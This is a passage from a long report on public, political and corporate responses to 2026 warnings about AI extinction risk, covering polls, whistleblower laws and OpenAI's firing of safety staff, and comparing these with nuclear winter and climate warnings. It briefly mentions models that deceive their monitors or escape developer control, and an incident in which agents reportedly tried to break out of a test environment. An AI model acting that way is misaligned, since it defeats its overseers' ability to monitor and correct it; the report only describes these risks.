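In 2023, YouGov asked how concerned people were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". A commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, objected that "concerned" is ambiguous. A person might be concerned because extinction seems likely, or because it would be terrible even if it's unlikely. So the 19-point rise among liberals doesn't necessarily mean that the share who expect AI to kill everyone rose by 19 points. Some may have become more willing to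 say that the subject troubles them.

Other September polls also found Democrats more worried, though the gap varied with the question. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, compared with 60% of Trump voters. Landymore notes that the two groups were equally likely to choose "almost certain". The gap was wider in the Economist/YouGov poll, where Democrats were 24 points more likely than Republicans to call AI's risks very serious. CNN found that 85% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI.

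President Trump's comments may help explain the split, because they gave Republicans who trusted him a reason to discount the warnings. According to SmarterArticles, when reporters asked him about extinction on 11 September, he said he had no concerns about it, only about losing the AI race. Two days later, he blamed "very negative forces" for raising fears of things that wouldn't happen, and he soon called the fears a hoax.

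But some of the split may be older than his remarks. In February and March, YouGov asked 2,177 adults about "a technology" ending the human race, and 46% of Democrats were concerned, compared with 37% of Republicans. That question wasn't specifically about AI, so it doesn't show when liberals became more worried about AI. YouGov's figures for 2023 and 2026 don't show this either, because the change could have happened at any time between them. Liberals might, for example, have come to associate the AI industry with a president they oppose.

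Trump also hadn't persuaded his own voters to want faster development. In the Politico poll, 44% of Trump voters preferred to pause AI development and 40% to continue it, while Harris voters favoured a pause by 58% to 28%. This is more encouraging than the YouGov trend for researchers who hope to reach conservatives, because a Republican who isn't worried about extinction may still support a pause because of jobs or data centres.

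### What an hour of discussion did

Most people saw the September warnings in headlines or short clips. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* measured the effect of a longer presentation, Soares's book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026, which lasted about an hour including the conversation and audience questions. Soares wrote the study with Greg Kestin, the Harvard physicist who led the conversation, so both had a stake in the event going well.

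About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming AI companies would go largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Kestin and Soares report this as a rise from 50% to 70%, using the midpoint of each range.

The median makes the rise look larger than it was. Because people answered in ranges, the median could either stay the same or jump to the next range. The average rose by only 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 a lower one.

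Newcomers to the subject changed the most.

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The last row describes ten people, two of whom lowered their estimates, so it is weak evidence that experts resist the argument. The pattern in the other rows is more believable. Before the event, people who knew a lot about the subject gave estimates similar to newcomers', so newcomers' larger increases weren't simply the result of lower starting estimates.

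The audience's average confidence in their estimates also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, even though Kestin had put counterarguments to Soares, who had time in the long discussion to explain conditions and doubts.

Many people were new to the subject in September, and if they resembled the newcomers in the Harvard audience, a long interview could have moved them more than a headline did. But the Harvard audience had chosen to hear about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and more than half already put the risk at 40% or higher. Some may have raised their estimates because they felt expected to, although the survey was anonymous. Nobody surveyed them again a month later, and no comparison group read only headlines. Hoes and Gilardi found small changes after people read five headlines, but on a different scale, so the two studies can't show how much more an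 hour of discussion changes people's views.

### What politicians and companies did

Politicians in Britain and from both US parties, including the Republican senator Ted Cruz, responded within about 48 hours of the thread. The *Guardian* asked Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, to comment for an analysis it published on 9 September. Quick comments like these are easier to attribute to the thread than larger responses, because some of those had begun before it.

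| Response | Date | Relation to the thread | What it committed anyone to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's bill to ban superintelligence | Announced 3 September, unveiled 23 September | Began earlier | Nothing unless it becomes law |
| Trump's dismissals of extinction fears | From 11 September | Followed | Nothing |
| Amodei's first essay on pacing | 12 September | Followed, though he also cited AI's recent progress | Promises by his own company |
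| Endorsements by Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind | Days after the essay | Followed the essay | A promise from Altman to match Anthropic's first commitment |
| Anthropic's delay to training its next model | Announced 30 November | Followed, cause unclear | At least six weeks without pretraining that model |

Sanders and Casar's bill is the clearest example of a proposal that coverage could have helped but did not start. It would pause frontier development, with penalties modelled on those for illegal nuclear weapons work. The two men announced it five days before Coxon posted the thread, so it was not a result of the thread. By the time they formally unveiled the bill, far more people had heard the argument for it. That might win the bill votes, but Congress would still need to pass it and Trump would need to sign it.

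Company leaders mostly responded with public statements. Musk posted "Dario is right" and Hassabis called the direction correct, but neither statement required his company to do anything. On 15 September, The Express Tribune carried a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working to create an AI standards body. That work may have begun before the thread, and a voluntary body could do little if a member ignored it.

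Anthropic put off pretraining its next model until January to improve security and alignment, according to Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. This delay is the nearest thing to a binding act by a company, and it is better evidence of a change than another statement of concern because it loses Anthropic time against its competitors. But Amodei said that no incident had prompted it, smaller-scale research continued, and Anthropic can reverse the decision. Nobody outside the company can say whether it would have delayed the training if Coxon had left quietly.

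The public seemed closer to Amodei's position than to a ban. CBS News found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Politico offered a choice between pausing and continuing, and 48% chose a pause. Some of them might have preferred a slowdown if offered one, so citing the 48% as support for a ban would be an overstatement.

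People were much less willing to leave the matter to the companies. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted independent safety standards even if they slowed development. This supports Karpf's objection to letting Amodei set the pace. People can consider Amodei sincere and still not want him to decide how much risk everyone takes. About half of respondents in the Politico poll thought AI leaders sincerely believed their warnings, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

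### The midterms

The US midterm elections in November 2026 gave the warnings a chance to affect votes. In CNN's September poll, 64% of registered voters said AI and data centres would be very important in the elections. The result can't be compared with Jain's poll, where 6% of voters put AI in their top two issues, because the questions are too different. Voters can call many issues very important when a pollster names them. CNN also asked about AI and data centres together, and data centres worry people who have never heard of superintelligence.

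Democrats won both houses of Congress in the 2026 midterms. According to *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills blamed on data centres. These issues are much closer to voters' daily lives than the risk of extinction. The publication Transformer wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

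If Congress passes such a law in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much September's coverage contributed. Coxon would have had little influence on a rule about data centres' electricity use. A mandatory safety test for new frontier models would be stronger evidence of his influence, but Congress had other reasons to want one, including the summer's hacks.

### Did the worry last?

There is little evidence on whether people were still thinking about extinction by November. Nearly all the polls taken after the thread date from September, when the story was in the news every day. Roser's comparison came out on 16 November, but the Pew survey in it dates from June. The elections suggest that AI remained a political subject, mainly because of its more immediate effects.

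SmarterArticles argues that the warnings changed nobody's behaviour, even though most Americans told pollsters that they saw a risk to humanity. Its most vivid evidence is a London march of about 300 people, which the campaign group PauseAI called the largest AI safety protest ever held. The march took place on 28 February, more than six months before the thread. The post also cites a March Gallup survey of Americans' worries in which AI doesn't appear, but AI wasn't one of the 16 worries people could choose. The march and the survey show that few people had organised around AI risk by the spring, but they can't show what happened after September.

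Protest attendance, donations to campaign groups and letters to members of Congress would be better measures, if someone compared the weeks before 8 September with the months after. They would also help to separate fatigue from indifference. The numbers should have risen in September and fallen back by November if people tired of the subject, but stayed flat if people never cared enough to act.

The polls give only indirect evidence about fatalism, the belief that nothing can prevent a disaster. Landymore calls the 17% who chose "almost certain" in the Politico poll "quite fatalistic". But someone can think a disaster almost certain on the present course and still want to change it, as Yudkowsky does. The public as a whole doesn't look resigned, since 91% told Quinnipiac that it was important for the United States to set guardrails for AI. A breakdown of the Politico results could show whether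 the 17% were less likely than other respondents to want a pause.

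## What can official channels do that the press cannot?

Coxon's thread reached a huge audience, but no journalist could make Anthropic hand over its test results or delay a model. Official channels inside the company, at a regulator or in a legislature reach far fewer people, but some of those people can force a company to act. A researcher can also use these channels to report things that would be unlawful or dangerous to publish, such as a weakness in the security around a model. Someone with the kind of documents that Forlini found lacking in Coxon's thread can show them to a regulator in confidence.

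Employees first raise most concerns inside the company, where a manager already has access to the evidence but may also have caused the problem. Employees in California can skip this step and report directly to the state. Under European law, people can also skip it, but they are usually expected to try an official channel before they go public.

| | California's attorney general | EU AI Office | Press or social media |
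|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the warning | State lawyers | Officials who enforce the EU's AI Act | Journalists, then anyone |
| Confidential evidence | Yes, and the report is exempt from public records requests | Yes, through an anonymous inbox | Only what a source dares to leak |
| What they can compel | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation, through the courts, but no clear power over a lawful danger | Documents, model evaluations, limits on sales and large fines | Nothing |
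| Protection for the sender | Against retaliation, for employees only | Against retaliation, since August 2026 | Not explicit in California's AI law, conditional in the EU |
| Whether outsiders learn the result | A yearly anonymised summary, starting in 2027 | The sender can follow the report's progress | They see the warning, but may never learn whether anyone fixed the problem |

### California's SB 53

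California's governor signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) in September 2025. The law applies to companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

Any employee of a frontier AI company can report a violation of the law to the government. California's SB 53 added several legal requirements for these companies. For example, they must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, and the large ones must follow the safety frameworks they publish.

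Reporting a danger that breaks no law is harder. Only "covered employees" have protection for doing so, meaning those whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk.

SB 53's threshold for a "catastrophic" risk is far below mass death. The law covers a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user.

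The covered employee can take the report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The law doesn't list journalists, and LawAI, a legal research group, points out in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that it doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure even when the danger is imminent. LawAI also warns that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress, so talking privately with a senator could be as risky as giving an interview.

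If the company punishes the employee, SB 53 makes it easier for the employee to win a lawsuit. The employee has to show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same anyway. A judge can also order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues. The state's fine for retaliation is only $10,000, at most 0.002% of the revenue of any company that qualifies as large, so the threat of a lawsuit is a much better deterrent.

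### Could Coxon or Hubinger have used it?

SB 53 would not have helped Coxon much. He worked on pretraining, so he probably wasn't a covered employee. His main complaint was about the race between labs, which is neither a violation nor a single incident, so even an attorney general who agreed with his whole thread would have had nobody to charge.

Coxon's claim that executives sound calmer in the press than in private is closer to something the state could investigate. SB 53 forbids companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and any employee can report a violation. But the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a calm tone isn't necessarily a false statement. Coxon would have needed to identify a particular statement and show that the company knew it was false or misleading.

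Hubinger leads alignment science, so he is more likely to count as a covered employee. Human extinction after a loss of control would easily pass the 50-person threshold. But the danger must also be "specific", and the systems he fears don't exist yet. A court might decide that building towards such systems is already a specific danger, or that his fear is too speculative. Either way, he gave his estimate on X, which is not one of the channels SB 53 protects.

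Employees may not know whether the law applies to their company. In January 2026, LawAI reported that only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have passed the law's computing threshold. Other labs may have passed it without saying so.

### The EU's reporting tool

The European Commission's AI Office opened its own whistleblower channel at the end of November 2025. It accepts reports from contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies as well as employees (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). That is an advantage over SB 53, because AI companies often hire contractors to test their models for dangerous behaviour.

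The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a channel where the sender can write in any EU language, attach documents and get a secure inbox. The AI Office can use the inbox to ask questions without learning who the sender is. This helps with technical warnings, where the first message rarely contains everything an investigator needs.

A report to the AI Office must concern a breach of rules in the AI Act that the office has the power to enforce. CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* explains that national authorities enforce other parts of the Act, so the right recipient depends on the type of system and the rule it may have broken. A researcher may need a lawyer to work out where to send the report.

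For the first eight months, people who used the Commission's whistleblower tool had to rely mainly on anonymity. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) reported that legal protection against retaliation would begin on 2 August 2026. That protection comes from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), which covers people who report breaches of EU law in many fields.

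Unlike SB 53, the directive sometimes protects people who go to the press. Under Article 15, a person can go public after reporting to the authorities, with or without reporting internally first, if nobody takes appropriate action within three months, or up to six in some cases. A person can also go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a "risk of irreversible damage". The same applies if they have reasonable grounds to fear retaliation for reporting to the authorities. People who meet the conditions are also protected from lawsuits over defamation or trade secrets, if they reasonably believed that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach.

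The directive requires a breach of the law, even when the feared damage is as irreversible as extinction. Article 15 might protect an engineer in Paris who discovers that a lab has hidden a serious incident and calls a newspaper that afternoon. It does not protect an engineer who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast but breaking no law. An engineer in San Francisco could send the AI Office a report, but might struggle to enforce European protection against an American employer.

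### The proposed federal law

The United States has no general law protecting whistleblowers at private companies. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), written by three advocates of stronger protection, describes a patchwork of narrower laws. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers people who report a "substantial and specific danger", but only if they work for the government. Private employees are mostly protected only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as financial fraud, and most states protect only reports of illegal acts.

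Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to fill this gap. It would protect AI workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. The danger would not have to involve a violation of law or 50 casualties. The bill would also stop companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration. It covers reports to federal officials, members of Congress and people inside the company, but not to journalists.

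In June 2026, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. This gave the protections their best chance of becoming law so far, because Congress treats the defence bill as one it must pass. A broader draft law, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower protections. All three were still proposals on 20 August 2026. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

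Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face incident to show what the bill would change. If an OpenAI employee had realised beforehand that a model might break out of its test environment and had told a federal agency, it is unclear whether current federal law would have protected them. SB 53 might not have protected them either, since the employee would have had to foresee more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. The agents turned out to be looking for information they needed for a task.

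### Why an official report can fail

SB 53 protects an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law, but it gives nobody a clear power to remove the danger, so an official who believes the report might only be able to pass it on. LawAI found that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, lacks clear powers to make them change their behaviour. No federal authority has established that such risks fall within its jurisdiction.

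The definitions also exclude some serious dangers. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths doesn't qualify, nor does a risk of hundreds of deaths spread across separate incidents. A cyberattack by a model doesn't count if a person directed it, however much harm it does. Before reporting, an employee has to judge whether a danger meets these definitions, when even specialists can't predict the technology's effects. The employee may decide that it is safer to say nothing.

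Officials may not understand the reports they receive. A report that a model has learned to deceive its monitors might consist of logs and test results that only a few hundred people can interpret, most of them at the labs. LawAI says both California agencies need specialist expertise. Without it, officials will tend to ask the company for an explanation, and the company's answer will sound at least as expert as the employee's warning.

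Official procedures are also slow compared with AI development. Under SB 53, a large company must give an employee who files an internal report monthly updates and inform its directors once a quarter. Three months is a reasonable time to investigate an accounting fraud, but a lab could finish and release a new model in that time. If Coxon was right that AI might start to improve itself as early as 2027, a warning that passes through several offices could arrive too late.

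President Trump has called fears of extinction a hoax, so an employee might doubt that a federal agency under him would pursue a report about that risk. State law isn't a secure alternative. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a draft by a Republican and a Democrat in the House that would override state AI laws for three years. Under its own terms, SB 53 gives way where federal law overrides it. State politics can also weaken a law. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of people it protects.

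SB 53 requires large companies to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, but it doesn't explicitly forbid them from trying to identify the people who use it. LawAI thinks companies will often be able to do so. If only six people knew about a failed test, for example, the company would know that one of them had reported it.

### Would anyone hear about a success?

No private warning about catastrophic AI risk is publicly known to have led a government to act without press coverage. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because the rules that protect such warnings also hide them. California's SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly summary of the reports, but only with anonymised and combined information, and doesn't have to disclose in it whether any report led to a change.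 If only a few people have reported, the summary may have to be vague to avoid identifying them.

Companies and employees also have little reason to publicise a private complaint that succeeds. A lab that fixes a fault after such a complaint won't want to advertise the fault, and the employee who complained has got the result they wanted and still works there. The employees with a reason to call a journalist are those whose warnings led to no change.

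Press coverage can give the public a skewed picture of how well private reporting works. Suppose 20 employees each report a danger privately, their companies or regulators fix 15 of the problems, and two of the other five employees go to the press. Newspaper readers will hear of two failures and no successes, although private reporting worked three times out of four. The coverage could look the same if private reporting almost never worked.

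The closest thing to a visible success combined an official channel with publicity. In 2025, former OpenAI employees and outside experts published a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reported that the signatories asked them to block the company's plan to become a for-profit business, arguing that this would put its safeguards and charitable mission at risk. Both attorneys general had legal power over the plan because OpenAI was a charity. In May 2025, after discussions with their offices, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control. In October, the attorneys general allowed a revised plan to go ahead.

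The letter may not have caused the change, since both offices were already examining the plan. But the signatories had asked officials to use an existing power for a purpose the law recognised. Someone who reports a danger from a future model has no such official to write to if nothing illegal is involved.

### The 2024 "right to warn" letter

Many of these legal ideas go back to a June 2024 public letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, 11 of the signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI and two came from Google DeepMind. The signatories argued that employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because much of what worried them was legal.

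One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI when he left the company in 2024, although refusing put nearly $2 million of his vested shares at risk. Sayidali and colleagues write that the law offered him little protection and that OpenAI backed down in response to media coverage.

The letter asked AI companies to accept four principles, and they have had mixed success:

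- **No agreements that forbid criticism over risk.** OpenAI gave up enforcing its non-disparagement terms against most former staff in May 2024, shortly before the letter. SB 53 now bars contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, which is much narrower than a right to criticise.
- **An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body.** SB 53 requires large companies to have an anonymous internal process and to share its reports with their directors. It doesn't provide for the independent body.
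- **A culture of open criticism.** No law can easily require this, and OpenAI's staff were still arguing about it in October 2026.
- **No retaliation against people who go public after other routes fail.** The EU's directive protects something similar when there has been a breach of the law. SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect it.

The letter also influenced legislators. In its analysis of an earlier safety bill, SB 1047, the California State Assembly quoted the signatories' complaint that AI companies have only "weak obligations" to share what they know, and said the bill would strengthen those obligations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and its author, Scott Wiener, then wrote SB 53. So the signatories contributed to a law, but it took 15 months and protects less than they had asked for.

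Platformer criticised the signatories for calling OpenAI reckless without giving many details. Journalists made the same complaint about Coxon two years later. The complaint is fair in both cases, because readers can't judge an accusation without details. But the signatories were objecting to agreements that stopped them from giving details. A confidential channel with real powers would have let them hand over the details without publishing them.

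### Aschenbrenner's memo

A researcher can also be disciplined for using a company's own channels. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling future AI systems at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo arguing that the company's secrets were poorly protected against foreign spies. He shared it with the board after a major security incident. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI #8* that Aschenbrenner said the personnel department gave him an official warning for this.

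OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in 2024. The main official reason was that he had leaked information by sharing a planning document with outside researchers, but he said the company told him he was being fired rather than warned because of the security memo. OpenAI later told the *New York Times* that his security concerns had not led to his departure. If his account is right, he lost his job because he went to the board, the body with the most authority over the company.

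### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had also asked METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. Wang was a programme manager.

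OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, with several clear violations of its policies, but did not say what they were. It also did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. The company said in a public statement on 9 October that it had acted after "a thorough investigation", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

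Korbak said OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the stated reason for her firing was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but nobody did. Balesni believed the company had fired all three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

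On 8 October they published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. In it, they denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, which had published an article about the model on 1 September, and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. According to the letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. The three feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access, and said colleagues were now afraid to speak.

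OpenAI's and Korbak's statements could both be true. A company can tell an employee to talk to an auditor and still object to a particular file he sends or how he sends it. Korbak's reply establishes that he was allowed to talk to METR, but not what he was allowed to share. OpenAI has not shown that he broke a rule. It may have privacy or legal reasons for saying little about former employees, but without more information, outsiders can't tell a serious breach from a pretext. OpenAI's instructions to METR, the findings of the internal investigation and Wang's request to the IT department would answer most of the open questions.

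The uncertainty can discourage other employees whatever the real reason was. If OpenAI had named the rule that the three broke, their colleagues could follow it and keep raising concerns. Without knowing the rule, a cautious employee may avoid METR altogether. Wang thought this was the message to everyone still at the company. An earlier case had left staff with similar doubts. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denied, and that her objections had nothing to do with it.

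California's SB 53 might not help much in a dispute about METR, because its list of recipients of protected reports doesn't include outside evaluators, even those the company has invited in. If any of the three had also reported a catastrophic danger to a manager or the attorney general, they could argue that this report contributed to the dismissal, and OpenAI would then have to prove that it didn't. METR also has no authority over OpenAI, so Korbak was working with people who could see confidential evidence but couldn't make the company act on it.

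The press condensed this dispute as it had condensed Coxon's thread. Chan's (2026) Associated Press story is headlined *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, which is close to the researchers' version. OpenAI insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The article gives both sides, but someone who saw only the headline would think the cause was settled.

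## What happened when earlier scientists took grave warnings to the press?

Earlier scientists warned the press about nuclear war, the climate and genetic engineering. Enough time has passed to compare their warnings with later findings, but nobody can yet check whether Coxon and Hubinger are right about AI.

### Nuclear winter

On Sunday 30 October 1983, more than 10 million Americans received *Parade*, a magazine distributed with newspapers. The question on its cover was whether nuclear war would be the end of the world. Carl Sagan, a Cornell astronomer and the presenter of the popular television series *Cosmos*, wrote the cover story.

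In *Nuclear Winter*, Sagan (1983) described the effects that he and four colleagues had calculated for a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Smoke from burning cities would rise high into the atmosphere and absorb sunlight, warming the upper air and leaving the ground dark and cold. In their main case, a war of 5,000 megatons, inland temperatures would fall to −25 °C and stay below freezing for months, even in summer. Most survivors would starve. Sagan saw "a real possibility" that humans would become extinct.

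The publicity campaign about nuclear winter began months before the scientific paper appeared. According to Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a critical account, the organisers of a Washington conference on nuclear war hired a public relations agency in April, and *Parade* published Sagan's article on the eve of the conference. Fellman's *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold* recounts that on Halloween Sagan told the scientists and reporters there that he wished he were telling them only a ghost story. *Science* published the paper on 23 December. For nearly eight weeks, most people could read the conclusions but not the full calculations, although Sagan said that more than 100 scientists had already scrutinised the results.

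Sagan conceded in *Parade* that the team might have left out something important and that the effects might be milder. The World's *How the threat of nuclear winter changed the Cold War* (2016) quotes him as saying in October of that year that they might have made a serious mistake, "but I wouldn't want to bet my life on it". He was bolder about small wars, writing that 100 megatons exploded over cities, less than 1% of the world's arsenals, could cause cold and darkness almost as severe as in the main case.

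### How the estimates changed

The one-dimensional 1983 model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, so it couldn't show winds carrying heat from the oceans to the land. It also represented only crudely how rain washes out smoke. Researchers with better models soon got milder results. In *Nuclear winter reappraised*, Thompson and Schneider (1986) argued that the cooling would be more like autumn than winter, and people began to speak of a "nuclear autumn". Autumn temperatures in July would still ruin harvests, even though the name sounds harmless.

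*Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) reviews the main studies up to 2020. This table gives some of the results.

| Date of study | War modelled | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | US–Soviet, 5,000 megatons | land at about −20 °C after a month |
| Early 1990s | US–Soviet | land 10–20 °C colder than normal |
| 2007 | large war, 150 million tonnes of smoke | world 7–8 °C colder, for years |
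| 2007 | India–Pakistan | world about 1.25 °C colder, for years |
| 2018, Los Alamos laboratory | India–Pakistan | modest changes for a few years, no nuclear winter |
| 2020, Lawrence Livermore laboratory | India–Pakistan | more cooling than Los Alamos found, but shorter-lived than in an earlier study |

The first row gives a temperature, while the others give a change in temperature. If the land would otherwise average 13 °C, cooling to −20 °C is a drop of 33 degrees, so the estimates from the early 1990s are roughly a third to three-fifths of that.

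The cooling is still in dispute. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress requested, found major uncertainties at every stage, from the choice of targets to the effect on food supplies. It also noted that many older studies assumed wars with tens of thousands of powerful warheads, more than today's arsenals could supply.

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, explains that most studies find substantial cooling if a lot of smoke gets high enough in the atmosphere, but differ on whether it would. He says scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to find severe effects, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons tend to doubt them. The split isn't perfect, since the 2020 study from Livermore, a weapons laboratory, found more cooling than the one from Los Alamos.

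Sagan's central claim, that a large nuclear war could badly disrupt the world's climate, remains a serious possibility, although the temperatures he predicted were probably too low. His claim about small wars has less support. The 2007 study of a hypothetical war between India and Pakistan, using little more than one megaton, supports his view that a limited war could affect the whole planet. But its cooling of 1.25 °C is far milder than his months of frozen twilight, as expected for a war so much smaller than his 100-megaton case.

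### The attacks on Sagan

Sagan became the target for everyone who disliked the nuclear winter theory, although he had done relatively little of the science. Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* reports that his main contribution was to protect the project politically. Three of his co-authors worked at a NASA centre whose director feared antagonising the Reagan administration, and Sagan persuaded the director to drop his objections.

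The physicist Edward Teller, who wanted the United States to build more weapons and a missile shield, called Sagan a "propagandizer". Teller said the science was too uncertain to tell whether a war would cool the climate. Other critics had no obvious stake in the arms race. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a hostile blog post, quotes the physicist Richard Feynman as doubting that Sagan's team knew what they were talking about.

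Sagan's words also helped his opponents. He had written in *Foreign Affairs* that apocalyptic predictions require higher standards of evidence than other claims. Seitz (1986) quoted that sentence at the top of *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, a *Wall Street Journal* article that declared the theory dead. In 1991, Sagan warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells could disrupt harvests across much of Asia. The wells burned, but little of the smoke rose high enough, and the disruption he had warned of did not happen. He later admitted the mistake.

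### Did leaders listen?

Congress held hearings on nuclear winter and ordered the Defense Department to study it. The department replied in 1985 that the danger only strengthened the case for preventing nuclear war, and that American policy was already preventing it. Scouras and colleagues show that politicians on both sides used the theory to support what they already wanted. Reagan cited it to argue for his missile shield, and Soviet officials cited it as a reason for Washington to accept their arms control proposals.

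Scouras and colleagues found no definitive evidence that the theory of nuclear winter had a significant effect on arms reductions, and the end of the Cold War explains most of the later cuts more simply. The best evidence of Sagan's influence is that Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, in a 1988 meeting with Reagan, named him as a major influence on ending proliferation, according to Smithsonian magazine, though a compliment at a summit is weak evidence of why a government acted.

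### Hansen's testimony

On 23 June 1988, a very hot day in Washington, the NASA climate scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that the Earth was warmer than at any time since measurements began. He said he could link the warming to greenhouse gases with "a high degree of confidence". The next day, the *New York Times* put his testimony on its front page.

The *Times* changed the meaning of Hansen's best-known number. He had told the senators he was 99% confident that the warming was a real trend and not a chance fluctuation. The newspaper reported 99% certainty that greenhouse gases had caused the warming. Hansen was confident about the cause too, but he hadn't put a figure on it.

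Later measurements confirmed Hansen's forecast that greenhouse gases would warm the planet, though many colleagues had thought he was speaking too soon. His middle scenario predicted about 50% more warming than occurred over the next three decades, mainly because some greenhouse gases increased more slowly than he had assumed.

Government officials could also distort a warning. In 1989, the White House budget office edited Hansen's written testimony for another hearing to make his conclusions sound less certain. He told the senators about the edits, which became front-page news, so in this case the press helped restore his original meaning.

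Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 and agreed a climate treaty in 1992. But planning for the panel had started before Hansen spoke, and the treaty set no binding limits on emissions.

### Effective or honest?

In a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine, Stephen Schneider, the climate scientist who had helped to correct Sagan's estimates, described the temptation to drop caveats. He said that scientists promise to tell the whole truth, including their doubts, but also want to make the world better, which takes public support and therefore media coverage. That pushes them towards frightening scenarios and simple, dramatic statements that barely mention the doubts. Schneider called this a "double ethical bind" and said each scientist had to decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest.

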